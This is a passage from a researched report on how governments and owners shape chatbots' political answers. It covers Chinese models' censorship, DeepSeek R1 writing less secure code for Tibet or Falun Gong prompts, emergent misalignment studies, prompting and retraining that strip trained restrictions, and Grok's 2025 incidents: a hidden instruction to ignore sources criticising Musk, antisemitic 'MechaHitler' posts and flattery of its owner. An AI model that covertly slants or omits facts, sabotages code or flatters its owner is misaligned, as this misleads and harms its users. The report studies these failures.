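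That finding is uncertain. For crimes, any rate for China is based on only the nine of 57 China-born figures for whom the 80% agreement existed. Wenxiaoyan also wrote shorter answers than most models, and shorter answers omit more information of every kind. Most of the models that set the standard were Western, which could make non-Western models look worse.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) comes closer to showing a deliberate political pattern. It compares requests that are identical except for whether they concern China, a foreign country or a fictional one. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China. They were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. General caution about politics would not easily explain the difference between countries. The experiments could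 not determine whether the refusals came from the models' weights or the surrounding software, although the gap also appeared in models whose weights are public.

### An American evaluation of a Chinese rival

The US government has also tested DeepSeek. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

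The percentages are less dramatic. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that, in one dataset, DeepSeek's V3.1 followed such narratives in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran the weights on its own computers, so DeepSeek's app filters cannot explain the difference.

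CAISI has a stake in how American and Chinese models compare. The announcement calls the Chinese systems "adversary AI" and quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates". The published results count only Chinese government narratives, so they cannot show whether American models repeat Washington's. MeriTalk noted that CAISI described the results as preliminary. None of this makes the numbers false, and university researchers in Belgium and the United States also found DeepSeek restrictive on Chinese subjects. But CAISI chose which statements counted as misleading, so an independent group should repeat the test before anyone relies on the exact ratio.

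The same agency found an even larger language gap in Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. NIST warns that these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because they came from an expanded set of questions.

Such a gap can arise even without deliberate tuning for a domestic audience. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. The more likely explanation for these American models is their training text, much of which Chinese censors had already shaped. Noels and colleagues cite earlier work in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when users wrote in the simplified characters of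 the mainland, but not in the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong. To prove political post-training, an investigator should therefore compare a model before and after it, in the same language.

### Does a trained change spread to other subjects?

Naseh and colleagues made such a comparison by adding the censorship themselves. They trained a small Qwen model, with about 7 billion weights, on 1,000 reasoning examples plus up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With ten of those answers, the model censored 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with thirty it censored 95.5%. The researchers used only four graphics chips, so almost any company or ministry could make a political change to a small model.

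As the number of Taiwan examples grew, the model also censored more questions on ten other sensitive Chinese topics and more often answered science questions without first writing out its reasoning. Its mathematics and science scores barely changed, so a developer that checked only standard benchmarks would have missed these side effects. However, Qwen is a Chinese model, so the Taiwan examples may have strengthened restrictions already in its weights. The effects might spread less in a model without such restrictions.

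DeepSeek's political language may have spread in a similar way. CEIAS, a Central European research institute on Asia, describes a 2025 study that found party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism as well as politics. But slogans are common in Chinese writing on those subjects, so they could come from the original training text.

#### Ideological drift

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) provide the closest evidence on political tuning in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers, which were factually defensible and passed moderation checks. The retrained models leaned the same way as their training data on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste, and they kept their general abilities.

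The researchers also put the same examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, and the model moved in the same direction but not as far. Fine-tuning pushed some answers to extremes that the examples did not contain, including support for claimed links between race and IQ and for political violence.

A ministry could therefore supply an account of its economic policy in which each statement is defensible, and a developer that trained a model on it could find that the model's answers about policing had changed. The experiment used small, one-sided datasets, so the effect might be weaker if a developer mixed the ministry's examples into much broader training. The experiment also trained the model to give slanted answers, so it provides less evidence about the effects of an order to leave something out.

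Another experiment shows how hard such changes are to predict. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes training two versions of a Qwen model to prefer either coastal or southern sports teams. The researchers expected the coastal version to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative. Instead, the two versions gave similar answers to most of the nine preregistered questions, with no clear liberal or conservative lean, and both occasionally took radical positions. Because training with no political purpose can change a model's political answers, an outsider who finds such a change in a commercial model cannot assume that the company intended it.

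#### DeepSeek's insecure code

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, reports a stranger side effect. CrowdStrike gave 50 programming tasks to R1 and added irrelevant details, such as that the code was for a company based in Tibet. It tried 121 combinations of these details and sent each prompt five times, making 30,250 requests per model. It ran the downloaded weights directly, without DeepSeek's own software.

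R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added detail. A Western open model did so in 16%, according to Lawfare. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43% that CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". R1 also wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

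R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the task. No outside filter was present, so the refusals come from the weights, as CrowdStrike concludes. They are strong evidence of trained political behaviour, whether or not DeepSeek wrote any rule about Falun Gong and programming.

The evidence about insecure code is weaker. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code for particular groups, and suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate their names with something negative. But it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause. The original training text might have created the same associations, since these names often appear near accounts of conflict and hacking. CrowdStrike also chose to highlight the 27.2% figure from among 121 combinations, and some large differences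 would appear by chance.

DeepSeek also released smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. CrowdStrike found the same code problem in one of them, often in a more extreme form. But when Naseh and colleagues tested that model on their 10,030 prompts, they found censorship in only 0.15% of its responses. Political training could still have caused both behaviours, but that explanation is less convincing because the smaller model kept the code problem and lost almost all of the censorship. Researchers could test it better by training one copy of a model to refuse political questions and another to refuse equally many harmless ones, then comparing the code the two copies write.

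#### Narrow training with broad effects

CrowdStrike's explanation draws on an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then behaved in toxic and harmful ways on ordinary questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and one Qwen coding model, and it did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

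The control groups suggest that the spread of bad conduct depended on what the examples implied about the model's behaviour towards the user, and not simply on further training with code. But in the experiment, training on bad code led to bad conduct in general, whereas CrowdStrike's explanation requires political training to lead to bad code. The experiment also provides no evidence about what DeepSeek did or intended.

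Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) that found consistent misalignment in only two of 12 open-weight models, mostly at the largest sizes. It also cites Dickson (2025), who found misalignment rates well under 1% and saw even the educational examples raise misalignment above its starting level. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to small features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure the misaligned models almost at once, but not when the researchers made the good and bad examples look alike on the surface.

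By contrast, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, though it adds that researchers still dispute the cause. The two positions are closer than they look, because narrow training can produce broad changes, but at rates that vary widely between models and datasets. A developer therefore cannot rely on another company's result and has to test its own model after each political change, on subjects far from the one it meant to alter.

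### Removing a trained restriction

A system prompt or filter has no effect when someone runs the weights without it. Trained restrictions remain, but users may be able to get around them without retraining the model. Naseh and colleagues found a prompting technique that recovered full answers from R1 for 97.86% of their censored prompts. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* also reports that the strictest Chinese models were not the hardest to circumvent.

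Retraining can remove censorship more thoroughly than changing the instructions, but it does not ensure that the model's answers are accurate. Perplexity, an American AI search company, identified about 300 censored topics and retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about them. The resulting model, R1-1776, censored none of its answers to the 10,030 test prompts, but it may have become less accurate. Naseh and colleagues compared 600 of its answers with those they had obtained from the original R1 by prompting, and two OpenAI models judged the original more factual in 58% and 62.5% of cases. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the Tiananmen protests. The size of any loss in accuracy is uncertain because the judges were AI models and the researchers were defending their own technique.

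Someone can also avoid inheriting the restriction by training a different model on the restricted model's answers, a process called distillation. CTGT, a company in San Francisco, did this with DeepSeek's V4 Flash and compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the original answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model described evidence of "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models and sells distilled models, though not ones based on Chinese models. DeepSeek's six distilled versions of R1 are consistent with this result, since each censored at most 0.3% of the prompts in the R1dacted collection.

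By contrast, *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), found in its tests that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official framing of events. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how developers built on the models. A distilled model can start from weights that DeepSeek didn't train and learn only from a set of DeepSeek's answers, which may all concern finance or mathematics. A developer that adapts a Chinese model directly starts with that model's weights and keeps any slant that further training doesn't remove. Stock refusals are also easier to find and remove than a tendency to omit information.

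### One banned topic in one country

Suppose a government orders a developer to stop its chatbot from mentioning a massacre that the country's army committed in a port town in 1987. The order applies only to users inside the country, but the developer serves the same model everywhere. A student there asks for a summary of the country's history in the 1980s. To obey the order exactly, the chatbot would have to leave the massacre out of an otherwise normal summary, but still include it for a student in Canada who asked the same question.

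With a system prompt, the developer would add an instruction to conversations that appear to come from that country. The developer would get some users' locations wrong, because visitors use foreign phone connections and residents can disguise their location. The model might leave the massacre out of the summary but mention it when the student asks why the town has a memorial. It might also refuse to discuss the town at all. The instruction has to identify what the model should omit, so a student who gets the model to repeat it would learn that the topic exists and that someone wanted it hidden.

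A filter also has trouble locating the forbidden content. It could recognise the massacre's usual name, but the student's summary of the decade may contain only one sentence about it, and the filter would replace the whole summary with an error message. It would miss indirect references such as "what the soldiers did at the harbour", and it could block a question about a football match in the same town. The developer could ask the model to rewrite each blocked answer without the forbidden sentence, but would then be relying on an instruction again.

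Post-training would produce the smoothest answer for the student, with no error message or hidden instruction to discover. The student in Canada would get the same answer, because both use the same weights. The developer could train the model to omit the massacre only when a country code appears in the system prompt, but it would then have to ensure that the code always reaches the model and that the model never omits the event without it. Judging by the Taiwan experiment, the omission might also extend to the army's other abuses, which the order never mentioned. If the developer later released the weights, people in every country could download a model with the omission. If the country repealed the order, the developer would have to retrain the model to include the event, or return to older weights and lose later improvements.

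For this order, an instruction backed by a filter, both applied only in the one country, would do the least damage elsewhere. It would also fail fairly often, and users would sometimes notice. A government that refused to accept those failures would push the developer towards separate weights for its country, as OpenAI has reportedly been preparing for the United Arab Emirates. The omission would then not affect Canada, but the developer would have to train, test and update a second model.

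## Grok in 2025: political instructions that misfired

Elon Musk's company xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, many times during 2025, often to alter what it said about politics. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and promoted Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. Anyone on his social network, X, can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply, so mistakes that other chatbots might have made in private reached a large audience within minutes.

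There is no evidence that a government ordered any of these changes. They reflected the preferences of Grok's owner, or of employees who thought they were helping. But a developer that wanted to satisfy a state quickly would probably use the same method, and Grok is the best-documented case of how it can fail.

### February and May: two edits to the prompt

In February 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 3, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its reasoning. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the reasoning mentioned an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also told users that Musk had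 played no part and that xAI had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025).

The instruction therefore certainly existed, but xAI is the only source for who added it and why. Critics quoted in VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* suspected the company was protecting its founder's reputation.

Removing the line didn't fully restore the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI was also using other controls, such as fine-tuning. That is possible, but the softer answers alone don't prove it, because Grok draws on search results and posts that change daily. When someone asked xAI to be more open about such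 controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

A much more obvious failure followed early on 14 May, when Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives the examples of one user who asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service and another who asked about a baseball player's salary. CNBC reproduced the behaviour. Musk and Trump had both promoted the genocide claim, although Czopek notes that there is no evidence for it.

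One reply called the claim "highly debated" and then mentioned that South African courts had described it as imagined. The instruction had apparently made Grok bring up the subject, while its training still led it to include the rebuttal.

xAI explained that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had got around the company's review process. xAI did not disclose who it was, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) points out. Outsiders established what Grok wrote and when, but not who had edited the prompt. Grok told some users that its instructions required it to treat the genocide as real, but a chatbot can invent an explanation of its own behaviour as easily as any other answer.

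On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, writing that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". The Decoder suggests this was a side effect of the same edit, which was written for a dispute about South African farms, because the prompt reportedly included a general instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. xAI did not say whether the edit and the Holocaust answer were connected.

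xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to tighten its reviews, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock. According to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, Anthropic was one of the few other major AI companies that published theirs. The GitHub files gave outsiders something they rarely have, a dated series of instructions that they could compare with the chatbot's answers.

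### July: the "politically incorrect" line and the MechaHitler posts

Musk complained about Grok more often in June. When Grok answered that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016, he accused it of "parroting legacy media". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) confirms that the answer was correct. Musk also asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. The replies Czopek collected included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

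On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over that weekend, the company added two lines to the published prompt, instructing Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, linked the new wording to a rightward shift in Grok's answers. He compared it with the prompt from two months earlier, which had only warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream authority or media.

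The same day, Grok began posting antisemitic abuse. A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok replied that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism. When asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it recommended Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day and stopped Grok from posting text.

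A few days later, xAI published an apology and a longer explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had updated code "upstream" of the model, apparently software that helps assemble the text the model receives. The update accidentally brought back a set of old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day.

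To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the system and checking what changed. The company identified three lines in Grok's instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human, be engaging, and avoid repeating information from the original post.

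Those lines could combine to make hateful replies more likely. When a user writes something hateful and tags Grok, the software gives the model the whole thread with an instruction to match its tone. If Grok replies with abuse, that reply joins the thread and becomes part of the text the model is supposed to match the next time a user tags it.

### What caused the July posts?

The published line about political incorrectness can hardly have caused the trouble alone, although it was an obvious object of suspicion because xAI added it just before the trouble began and removed it before the trouble ended. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. But Willison (2025), in *Grok*, found almost the same wording in the prompt for Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July. xAI also kept the line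 in its revised instructions, adding only that such claims needed "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The blogger thezvi was confident that the same sentence would not have had a similar effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

xAI's explanation, the old instructions, fits the timing better. It also fits the reports, collected by thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, that only the public account on X misbehaved while the private version of Grok did not. An ablation is the right kind of experiment for finding a faulty instruction. But xAI published only its conclusions, and the company had a reason to prefer stale code as the culprit over its owner's political project. Willison also discovered that the sentence about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of the prompts that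 xAI had published. The GitHub files were incomplete, so outsiders could not have found the line in them or checked when xAI had used it before.

Some ugly replies may also have come too early for the upstream update to explain. Before describing the worst posts, thezvi quotes Grok telling a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In another exchange, Grok said that Jewish executives dominated Hollywood's major studios and influenced content with progressive ideologies. If Grok wrote these replies before the night of 7 July, the update cannot have caused them, and the weekend's changes are more likely to blame.

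Musk put more of the blame on users. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports that he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts" and later spoke of a "system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it. Neo-Nazi accounts did goad Grok, and thezvi warns that posts can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything the model received. However, some of the Nazi references came without prompting, and people had been provoking Grok since its launch, so users' posts explain much of the content but not why it appeared that week. An observer quoted by thezvi noticed that xAI had recently deleted instructions to treat X posts and search results with caution, which would have given hostile users more influence.

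The underlying model must have contributed something, since no instruction can draw out language that the model never learned. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised, because developers first train these models on unfiltered text from the internet. thezvi thought recent fine-tuning was the most likely main cause and also raised the possibility of emergent misalignment. xAI denied that the model was at fault, and the reports about the private version support that denial if both versions used the same weights.

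The evidence favours a combination of causes. Instructions specific to X let hostile posts set the tone of Grok's replies, the weekend's edits probably weakened the remaining restraints, and the model had learned the vocabulary in training. It is still unclear whether xAI had also fine-tuned the model in a way that made this easier.

Musk did not seem to believe that instructions were enough. When the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained about "woke" answers, Musk replied that Grok had learned from an internet "overrun with woke nonsense", according to TechCentral. VentureBeat's *Musk's attempts to politicize his Grok AI are bad for users* recounts that in June 2025 he proposed using a future Grok to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, and complained of "far too much garbage" in other models. He would have had little reason to propose this if a better system prompt could have produced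 the answers he wanted.

### Grok 4 looks up its owner

Within days of Grok 4's release, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, and 54 of the 64 citations in its answer concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). When Willison asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict and replied "Israel". AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed the behaviour with a question about colonising Mars. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that a question about the best type of mango did not trigger it.

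Grok probably had no hidden order to agree with Musk. It readily repeated its system prompt, which did not mention Musk and told it to consult sources representing all sides. Willison suggested that Grok looked for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. Slightly rewording the question produced results that supported this explanation. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok produced a long comparison of both sides' arguments. Another user saw Grok search for its own past statements and answer "Palestine".

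xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It also disclosed that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, had searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" posts, so one failure had become source material for the next. The company added a line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

In November 2025, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and could beat the boxer Mike Tyson. Particle News' *Grok's founder-flattering answers lead to deletions and system-prompt change* reports that Google's Gemini rated James clearly fitter. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", while PC Gamer's *Grok AI temporarily so sycophantic it claims Elon Musk is the best* called it extremely likely that he had arranged the praise himself. Neither Musk nor the article offered much proof. xAI then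 changed the prompt to stop Grok from using older posts by Musk, xAI and Grok as context, which suggests the company thought those posts were at least part of the problem.

### How far the prompts moved Grok's answers

The incidents above attracted attention because they were extreme. In September 2025, the New York Times analysed quieter changes to Grok, using the prompts that xAI had posted on GitHub. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API. They repeated the questions with system prompts from different dates to recreate its earlier behaviour.

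By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

The changes did not form a steady trend. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the MechaHitler posts shifted Grok's answers markedly to the left, and that the shift lasted only days. Some individual answers changed completely:

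| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | Declined to say without "neutral statistics" (May) | More violent incidents are associated with the left (July) |
| How many genders are there? | "Potentially infinite" (8 July) | Only two (11 July) |
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilization? | Misinformation and disinformation | Low fertility rates |

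For the last row, WBUR (2025) reports that Musk disliked Grok's answer about misinformation and promised to "fix that by morning". The new answer matched a concern about birth rates that he had often expressed.

The method isolates the effect of instructions well. If the reporters used the same model throughout, retraining cannot explain the differences between prompts. The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses without the editorial instructions, and found it much more neutral, close to ChatGPT and Gemini. That makes it hard to attribute the slant on X to the model's training.

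The figures also count only how many answers moved in each direction, not how far. The 41 questions were written for Americans, so they cannot be used to measure how Grok's answers about Turkey or India changed. They were sent through the API, without the threads of hostile posts that mattered so much on 8 July. Prompts taken from xAI's published files could not recreate the effect of the old instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's behavior that day, because those instructions were missing from the files.

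### How governments reacted

Turkey was the first country to act against Grok. On 9 July 2025, a court in Ankara ordered restrictions after Grok posted vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. AP's *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok* (2025) described the order as a ban on the chatbot, but Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reported that only about 50 posts were blocked and found that Grok was still accessible.

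Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account* helps reconcile the two reports. Turkish authorities ordered a ban on Grok during their investigation, but nobody implemented it. In a separate ruling on 9 July, the Ankara court blocked the 50 posts to protect national security and public order. X deleted some of them and hid others from users in Turkey. A later court order against Grok's whole X account had also not been enforced when Bianet reported it.

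The ruling covered only those 50 posts, so X could comply in Turkey without changing Grok's answers elsewhere. But blocking old posts does not stop the model from generating the same insult again.

Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, wrote to the European Commission on 9 July asking it to investigate an alleged breach of the Digital Services Act, according to Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. A spokesperson said the next day that the Commission was in touch with X, as Euronews' *EU Commission talking to X about Grok’s antisemitic comments* (2025) reported.

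The European Commission did not open a formal investigation of Grok until 26 January 2026. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that the investigation concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service in the EU. According to PAP, Gawkowski said that the Commission had acted at Poland's request, but his main complaint by then was about sexualised images that Grok had generated. The investigation is therefore weak evidence of how the EU treats political slant in a chatbot.

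#### American agencies buy Grok

The US government was considering xAI as a supplier when the July posts appeared. The General Services Administration (GSA) told staff to remove Grok from a planned offering shortly before the announcement. Two employees told Wired they believed the MechaHitler posts were the reason, though the official reason is unclear, according to Futurism's *Dampened Enthusiasm*. FedScoop reported that GSA launched a government-wide AI platform in August without xAI's models, which it was still reviewing.

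The White House then intervened. In an email obtained by Wired and quoted by Frank Landymore of Futurism, a GSA commissioner told colleagues that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". On 25 September, GSA (2025) announced an agreement giving federal agencies access to xAI's models. The price was 42 cents, according to Roytburg (2025). GSA said the deal had the lowest price and longest term of any such agreement so far, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*.

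Two months earlier, Trump had signed the executive order on ideological neutrality. An essay in Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that the administration's own AI policy should have stopped agencies from continuing to use Grok. More than thirty organisations had warned the White House about Grok's safeguards.

There are three points in the government's defence. The detailed guidance on neutrality did not appear until December, so the September agreement did not have to include its terms. The order also allows ideological judgments that users can readily see, and xAI published most of its instructions. Finally, agencies were buying models, not the @grok account, and the Times had found the version without X's instructions fairly neutral.

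These points may answer the charge that the purchase was illegal, but they don't explain why the White House was in such a hurry. If a developer had instructed its chatbot to favour the left, and the chatbot had then praised a mass murderer, it is hard to imagine the same administration asking for it back "ASAP". The episode suggests that how a neutrality rule is applied can depend heavily on who enforces it and which company is selling.

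### From an owner's wishes to a state's demands

States that ask for a different political slant usually use general terms, such as "core socialist values" or "ideological neutrality". xAI's instructions were similarly general. The phrase "politically incorrect" did not specify a subject or a limit, so the model had to infer from its training what such a claim sounds like. A developer that pasted a ministry's phrase into a system prompt would take the same risk, which it could reduce by specifying the subject, giving examples of acceptable answers, and testing the new prompt on unrelated questions before release.

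Google made a comparable mistake from the opposite political direction. In February 2024, its Gemini chatbot generated pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers and American Founding Fathers who were not white. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people, without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The aim was reasonable for a request such as "a doctor", but the rule had no exception for history. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Given both companies' mistakes, such failures are unlikely to be limited to one side of politics.

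In the Times analysis, instructions intended to make Grok less "woke" moved its economic answers and many of its social answers in opposite directions, which poses a different problem for a government that wants a consistent line. The pseudonymous commentator Roon, whom thezvi quotes, argued that prompting against a model's ingrained worldview produces a "bundle of internal contradictions", and that doing it properly takes thousands of carefully written training examples. A ministry might not notice the contradictions if it checked only the ten questions it cared about.

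Grok 4's searches for Musk suggest that a model may also favour someone without being instructed to. If a chatbot has learned that a government owns or licenses its developer, it might look up that government's position before answering. Nobody has shown a model doing this for a state, and Musk is an unusually famous owner who posts constantly on the network that Grok searches. Testing for this behaviour would still be worthwhile in any national version.

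Other features of the Grok case probably make the danger look greater than it is. Musk could demand a change and expect it by the next morning, whereas a law or contract normally gives a developer weeks or months to test one. Most chatbots don't answer in public threads full of people trying to provoke them. xAI also had poor controls, which let one employee change the politics of the whole service in February and let someone do so again in May. A more careful company might follow a mandate without a failure as conspicuous as MechaHitler, but outsiders would find its subtler errors harder to spot.

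The lines missing from xAI's published prompts are the most troubling part for regulators who rely on vendors to disclose their system prompts. xAI was among the most open companies about its prompts and had promised to publish every change. Yet on the morning of 8 July, the GitHub files did not contain the sentence about offending people that xAI later blamed for the posts.

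## Rewriting public specifications on political topics

xAI's published prompts were short orders to one chatbot, and the company could reverse them in an afternoon. A model specification is harder to change, because it has to state a general rule that the developer can defend to users, customers and governments at the same time. OpenAI has published such rules since May 2024 and has revised the political ones several times. Anthropic set out its own at length in January 2026. Both companies want their models to stay out of partisan disputes by default, but they describe this goal differently, and neither description would satisfy every government.

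### OpenAI's political rules, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in May 2024, handled political behaviour through defaults. These included "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind", as listed in the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* also gave a rule about complying with applicable laws and noted that legality could depend on where the business customer and the user are. OpenAI therefore recognised from the start that one rule could produce different results in different countries, although it was thinking of illegal acts, not political opinions.

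The version of 12 February 2025 gathered the political rules into a chapter called "Seek the truth together". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented the change as a commitment to "intellectual freedom", meaning that AI should let people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions, however controversial the topic. A model would still refuse to give detailed instructions for building a bomb, but it should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully and without promoting an agenda. According to *OpenAI pledges that its models won't censor viewpoints*, the new text warned that a model which often avoided or censored sensitive subjects could exclude some opinions from public debate. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in the same version that its defaults would not work for all users and contexts.

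Three rules from this chapter matter most for a government that wants different answers. The wording below comes from the October 2025 version.

**"Don't have an agenda"** forbids the model to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. OpenAI's definition of steering includes psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, leaving out certain viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics. The rule has no stated authority level. It appears to be a heading for the narrower rules beneath it, which have their own levels.

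OpenAI's rule against the model having an agenda "of its own" leaves a large exception for agendas that customers supply. OpenAI allows a think tank or ministry to buy access to the model and instruct it to argue for one side. Training the model on a ministry's opinions would be much harder to reconcile with the rule, because the model would then offer those opinions to everyone as if they were the ordinary answer.

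The principle "Assume an objective point of view" is a user-level default, so only an explicit instruction can override it. On factual questions, the model should favour the position with the best scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. Where several views are significant, it should give the strongest arguments for each and allot space according to their "level of acceptance and evidential support".

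The Model Spec's rule allots space to views according to their acceptance and evidence, but the two can conflict, and the rule does not specify whose acceptance counts. Almost every official source in mainland China accepts that Taiwan is part of China, while few people in Taiwan do. A developer could therefore follow the same rule in Beijing and Taipei and give Beijing's claim very different amounts of space.

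Under **"No topic is off limits"**, the model should not avoid a subject merely because it is sensitive. OpenAI reasons that refusing to discuss a polarising topic implicitly endorses the status quo. The rule is a guideline, the lowest level, so hints in the context can override it. A shop's customer-service assistant could probably decline to discuss an election even if the shop had never mentioned elections. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the same levels for this rule and the objectivity rule in the February version, so OpenAI did not change them between the two versions.

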